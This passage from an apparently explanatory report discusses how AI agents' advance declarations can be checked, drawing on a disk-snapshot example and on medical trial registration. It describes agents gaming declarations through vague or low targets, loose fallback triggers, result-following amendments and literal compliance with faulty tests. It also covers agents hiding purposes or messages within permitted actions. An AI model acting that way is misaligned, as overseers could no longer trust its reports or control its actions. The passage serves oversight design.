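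If amendments are frequent, users could also start approving them out of habit, so the harness should show only what has changed since the version they approved. Shortening the wait is better still. The agent should check the facts just before it asks for approval and start work soon afterwards. If the wait fell from three days to one hour, the chance that at least one snapshot had come under hold would drop from about 30% to 0.5%, and few jobs would need an amendment for that reason.

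## How can a declaration be gamed, and what counters it?

An agent games its declaration when it satisfies the wording without doing what the user wanted. It can promise very little when it writes the declaration, or use a loose phrase in it as an excuse during the task. The table lists seven weaknesses that make this possible, with examples from the snapshot task.

| Weakness | Example | Sign in the record | Remedy |
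|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome too vague to fail | "Improve the disk situation" | Nobody can name a result that would count as failure. | Require a number, a starting point and a time of measurement. |
| Target too low | The agent promises 100 GB when 200 GB was within reach. | It meets nearly every target it sets. | Let the user set the target. |
| Scope wider than needed | The agent lists all forty snapshots and moves twelve. | Much of the declared scope goes unused, task after task. | Ask for a reason for each object, and cut what similar tasks never use. |
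| Reasons that omit what matters | "These snapshots are old", with no mention that the finance team uses them | The reason describes the problem but not what the change will affect. | Require each reason to name the object and the expected effect. |
| Literal compliance | The database disk gains 200 GB, but the moved snapshots fill the other disk and that night's backups fail. | The declared measure improves while a related one gets worse. | Also measure things the declaration doesn't mention. |
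| Loose trigger | The agent stops because "conditions looked risky". | It takes the fallback far more often than other agents do on similar tasks. | Let the harness test the trigger, and have someone retry a sample of abandoned tasks. |
| Amendments that follow the results | The target falls from 200 GB to 180 and then 150 as the agent runs out of snapshots. | Each change moves the target towards the result the agent already has. | Compare the result with the first declaration as well as the last. |

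These signs justify a closer look but don't prove gaming. An agent that gets harder tasks will take its fallback more often, and an agent may leave part of its scope unused because only the fallback needed it.

The combined effect of small amendments is easy to miss. If a reviewer approves five amendments that each lower the target by 10%, a target of 200 GB falls to 200 × 0.9^5, or about 118 GB. A reviewer who sees only the latest change may find each one reasonable, so the harness should also show the total change since the first version.

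### Which weaknesses have appeared in AI agents?

Agents showed two of these weaknesses in studies described earlier. In EPISTEME's five unexposed cheating runs, the agents gave reasons that left out the cheat. On ImpossibleBench, agents complied literally with faulty tests by writing programs that returned whatever the tests expected. But those agents were satisfying tests someone else had written rather than declarations of their own.

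Models have also written scopes that were too wide, as in the trials of intent certificates, where some limits were missing or loose. This looks more like error than gaming, since those models gained nothing from a wide scope.

The argument that agents may game declarations through vague outcomes, low targets, loose triggers and shifting amendments is based on incentives and on what people do in similar situations. The agents that quit most of their tasks in the study described earlier were facing risky tasks, so their quitting is not evidence that agents use triggers as an excuse.

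### Gaming, habit and error

An agent that lists the wrong snapshots because it misreads "old" has made an error. If an agent writes "clean up the disk" in every declaration because its training data contains many such phrases, it is acting out of habit. It would be gaming the declaration deliberately if it chose that phrase because the phrase is easy to satisfy.

A model's intentions are hard to establish, and training can lead a model to game its declarations without intending to. A model rewarded for doing what it declared may learn to write vaguer declarations without reasoning about the reward.

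The direction of the mistakes can help distinguish error from habit or deliberate gaming. Suppose an agent misreports the space it freed in 20 tasks. If it overstated the amount in about half of them, it was probably careless. If it overstated the amount in 19, chance is a poor explanation, because random errors would lean that far in its favor only about once in 50,000 times. This doesn't prove deliberate gaming, because a habit can also lean one way. A developer could then change the scoring so that low targets score no points. If the agent's targets rise, the scoring was at least part of the reason they were low.

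The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions can prevent errors, and a form with required fields can break a habit of vague writing. To counter deliberate gaming, the harness needs evidence that the agent can't influence.

### How scoring rewards the wrong target

A score can influence an agent through training or through a company's decision about which agent to keep using. Suppose an agent can choose one of three plans, each of which frees either the full amount or nothing. The table shows the average score for each plan under three scoring rules.

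| Target | Chance of success | 1 point for meeting the target | Points equal to the target, if met | The same, minus 100 points for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 99% | 0.99 | 99 | 98 |
| 200 GB | 80% | 0.80 | 160 | 140 |
| 400 GB | 45% | 0.45 | 180 | 125 |

If the agent earns a point just for meeting its own target, it does best by choosing 100 GB. If it earns points in proportion to the target, it does best by choosing 400 GB, although that plan fails more often than it succeeds. The user needs 200 GB and gains nothing from more, so neither rule leads the agent to the plan that suits the user.

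Subtracting points for a miss can correct this. With a penalty of 100 points, the 200 GB plan has the highest average score. Any penalty between about 57 and 321 points would work, but whoever sets the penalty needs to know the chances of success fairly well.

A simpler solution is for the user to set the target. If only a result of at least 200 GB counts, the agent does best by choosing the plan with an 80% chance of success. But the user needs to know what is feasible, since asking for 400 GB would make failure more likely than success. If the user relies on the agent's estimate, the agent can understate what is possible to get an easier target. The harness can limit this by adding up the sizes of the eligible snapshots itself.

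The agent could also state its probability of success and receive a score for accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, counts success as 1 and failure as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the agent states q, the average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent gets its best average score by stating the true chance, because that makes the first term zero. For the 200 GB plan, stating 80% gives an average score of 0.16, while stating 99% gives 0.196. An honest 80% also helps the user, who might order another disk in case the plan fails.

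But the second term depends on the plan. It is 0.0099 for 100 GB, 0.16 for 200 GB and 0.2475 for 400 GB, so an agent that chooses its own target still does best with 100 GB. It could do even better by stating a 0% chance of success and then doing nothing, which gives a perfect score of 0. The accuracy score therefore has to be combined with a target that someone else sets and a reward for reaching it. If freeing 200 GB earns one point and the Brier score is subtracted, an honest attempt averages 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64 points, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

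Fallbacks create a similar problem. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point, failing earns nothing and taking the fallback earns 0.9. An agent with an 80% chance of finishing does better by taking the fallback immediately. If the fallback earns nothing, the agent has no reason to take it even when it should. The harness could give credit for a fallback only after confirming that the trigger fired. It should also check what caused the trigger, because an agent could open a snapshot itself and then report that the snapshot was in use.

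### What medical trials show

Medicine has the best-documented experience with advance declarations. A clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as survival, pain and time in hospital. Researchers who choose which to emphasize after seeing the data can make a useless drug look effective.

Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten outcomes, each with a 5% chance of falsely appearing to show a benefit. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the researchers must name a single outcome in advance, the chance is only 5%. (Outcomes in a real trial are often related, which usually makes the figure lower than 40%.)

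The same calculation applies to an agent that runs an unreliable test ten times and reports only the best result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, warns of a similar problem in research on AI models, where another run takes seconds and costs very little. She ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on how models respond to a misleading number, varying details such as the model and the prompt, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. She proposes, among other remedies, that researchers disclose how many versions they tried before registering their plan. A harness could similarly log every attempt an agent makes, including those before it submits its declaration.

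The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in 2004 that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. ICMJE (2005) confirmed that the rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005.

Ten years later, researchers were still changing their outcomes without saying so. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the outcomes the researchers had specified before the trial began. The reports correctly presented 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. The researchers also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Changes that the researchers openly declared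 counted as correct, so the discrepancies came from concealment or carelessness.

Fifty-eight of the trials had discrepancies. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter. One of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that any interested reader could compare the report with the registered plan. The comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial, so few readers are likely to do it.

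A registry therefore works only if someone compares it with the result. Some of the editors said they did check for discrepancies, but many still got through. For the snapshot task, a program can make the comparison in well under a second, but someone still has to run it and act on what it finds.

Much of the misreporting in trials may have come from misunderstanding. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed replies from 20 of the research teams and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. Some researchers thought they could specify outcomes after the trial had started, as long as they didn't yet know which patients had received which treatment. Goldacre and colleagues don't claim that these statements were deliberate misrepresentations, but they cite an earlier review that included eight studies of the effect of switching outcomes.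 In half the trials, switching favored statistically significant results, so the direction of changes deserves attention as well as their number.

Two of the trials had problems that an agent's declaration could share. One had three different sets of outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, so its researchers could choose which set to follow. The harness should store a single official version so that an agent can't do the same. In the other trial, the researchers had not said when they would take their measurements, which added 21 undeclared outcomes. An agent that doesn't say when it will measure free space could similarly choose the most favorable moment.

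Self-reports are a poor substitute for independent checks. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, studied trials that broke the rule requiring registration in advance. When the journal asked whether the trials had been registered in advance, 60 of the 72 researchers who answered about late-registered trials wrongly said yes. Of 176 trials that had broken the rule, 155 later appeared in a journal, and only about a sixth of the publications explicitly disclosed the problem. Researchers also sometimes change a trial's start date in the registry to make a late registration look early. The time on an agent's declaration should therefore come from the harness's clock.

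### Making deviations easy to report

The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes a table that psychologists Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton designed for reporting changes to a study's registered plan. For each deviation, researchers record the original plan, what they changed, when and why, and how the change affects the interpretation of the results. They can also list steps that the plan didn't mention.

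The article cites a study of 23 papers with registered plans, which found that all but two deviated from the plan and only one fully disclosed its deviations. Journal editors who answered a survey said they checked only about 65% of the time whether researchers had kept to their plans. They also said openly reported deviations would not greatly affect their opinion of a paper, while unreported ones would count against it. Researchers therefore have a reason to disclose deviations if somebody checks for them.

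In the snapshot task, a row of such a table might show that the agent declared twelve moves but made eleven, leaving snapshot 4 alone because of a legal hold, and freed 204 GB instead of 214. The harness can fill in everything except the reason, so the agent can't hide a deviation by leaving it out. A deviation table doesn't replace the amendment procedure.

Treating deviations harshly can discourage people from making declarations at all. Simine Vazire, editor-in-chief of the journal *Psychological Science*, argues that reviewers must also scrutinize studies without registered plans, because otherwise researchers will have an incentive not to register. Similarly, a company that investigates only the agents that depart from precise declarations gives developers a reason to write vague declarations or none.

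*ERC-8412*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, cites COMPare as evidence that registration alone is not enough. It would automate part of the comparison when someone pays an agent for work. The person paying first registers a list of requirements. A verifier later marks each one as met, unmet, waived or not applicable, and the program rejects a verdict of "satisfied" if any compulsory requirement is unmet. A careless or dishonest verifier could still wrongly mark a requirement as met, but anyone who disagrees can challenge that specific mark.

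The draft has no test results, and forum users have found gaps in its rules. In one version, the rules allowed no verdict on some work that met every compulsory requirement but too few optional ones. Strict rules need testing on unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

### What comparing words with actions can't find

A program can catch a deviation only if the harness can observe it. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system that would reduce what an agent can do without being observed. The agent submits a declaration before it starts, and the system gives it only the functions it has declared. An agent that hasn't declared network access, for example, has no function for using the network.

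Zhao and colleagues use the term "intent drift" for a mismatch between an agent's declaration and its real objective, as when an agent claims to be analyzing data while its code looks for passwords. They don't claim to detect every case, given the limits on analyzing programs discussed earlier. Instead, they aim to make it difficult for an undeclared purpose to have any effect. Their system would reject calls it doesn't recognize, restrict the programming language available to high-risk agents, and require a person or a policy to approve actions that affect the outside world.

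An agent could still pursue an undeclared purpose with the functions it has declared. It might fetch data, summarize it, write the summary to a permitted document and upload it. Each step would look normal, but together they could leak confidential information. Even the choice between two acceptable summaries could carry a hidden message. AgenticOS is a design presented without experiments, so it is unknown how many such attempts it would stop.

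Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, did test a system that compares descriptions with behavior, though it checked the tools that agents use instead of agents' own declarations. They collected 16 tools, half of which contained malicious code behind an innocent description. A set of fixed rules then decided which tools to reject, with more evidence at each stage:

| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
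|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 |
| Also the tools' requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Also the effects of test runs | 6 | 0 |
| Also the source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions alone were useless for telling malicious tools from harmless ones. Evidence from test runs removed the false alarms, but two malicious tools still passed, with a warning or restrictions. A test run exercises only some of a program's code, so a tool that misbehaves only in rare conditions may look harmless. Reading the source code can reveal such behavior, but it also led to the rejection of two legitimate tools with powerful functions. The sample is small, and the rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions.

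In a separate test, the rules correctly allowed or blocked all 20 tool-use scenarios, but Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, which weakens the evidence. A simpler version of the system also got all 20 right, but when they removed its rules about combinations of actions, it allowed four unsafe workflows. One of their examples combines a tool that reads a database with one that updates a project on GitHub. Each is harmless on its own, but using one after the other could send the company's records to an outside service.

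Declarations that are acceptable one at a time can combine in the same way. Suppose an agent declares that it will move twelve snapshots to the recoverable area, and does so. The next day, for a different task, it declares that it will save space there by keeping deleted files for one day instead of seven. It has kept to both declarations, but the finance team has lost most of the week it had to notice that its month-end copies were missing. To catch this, the harness would have to check each new declaration against the fallbacks that earlier ones still depend on.
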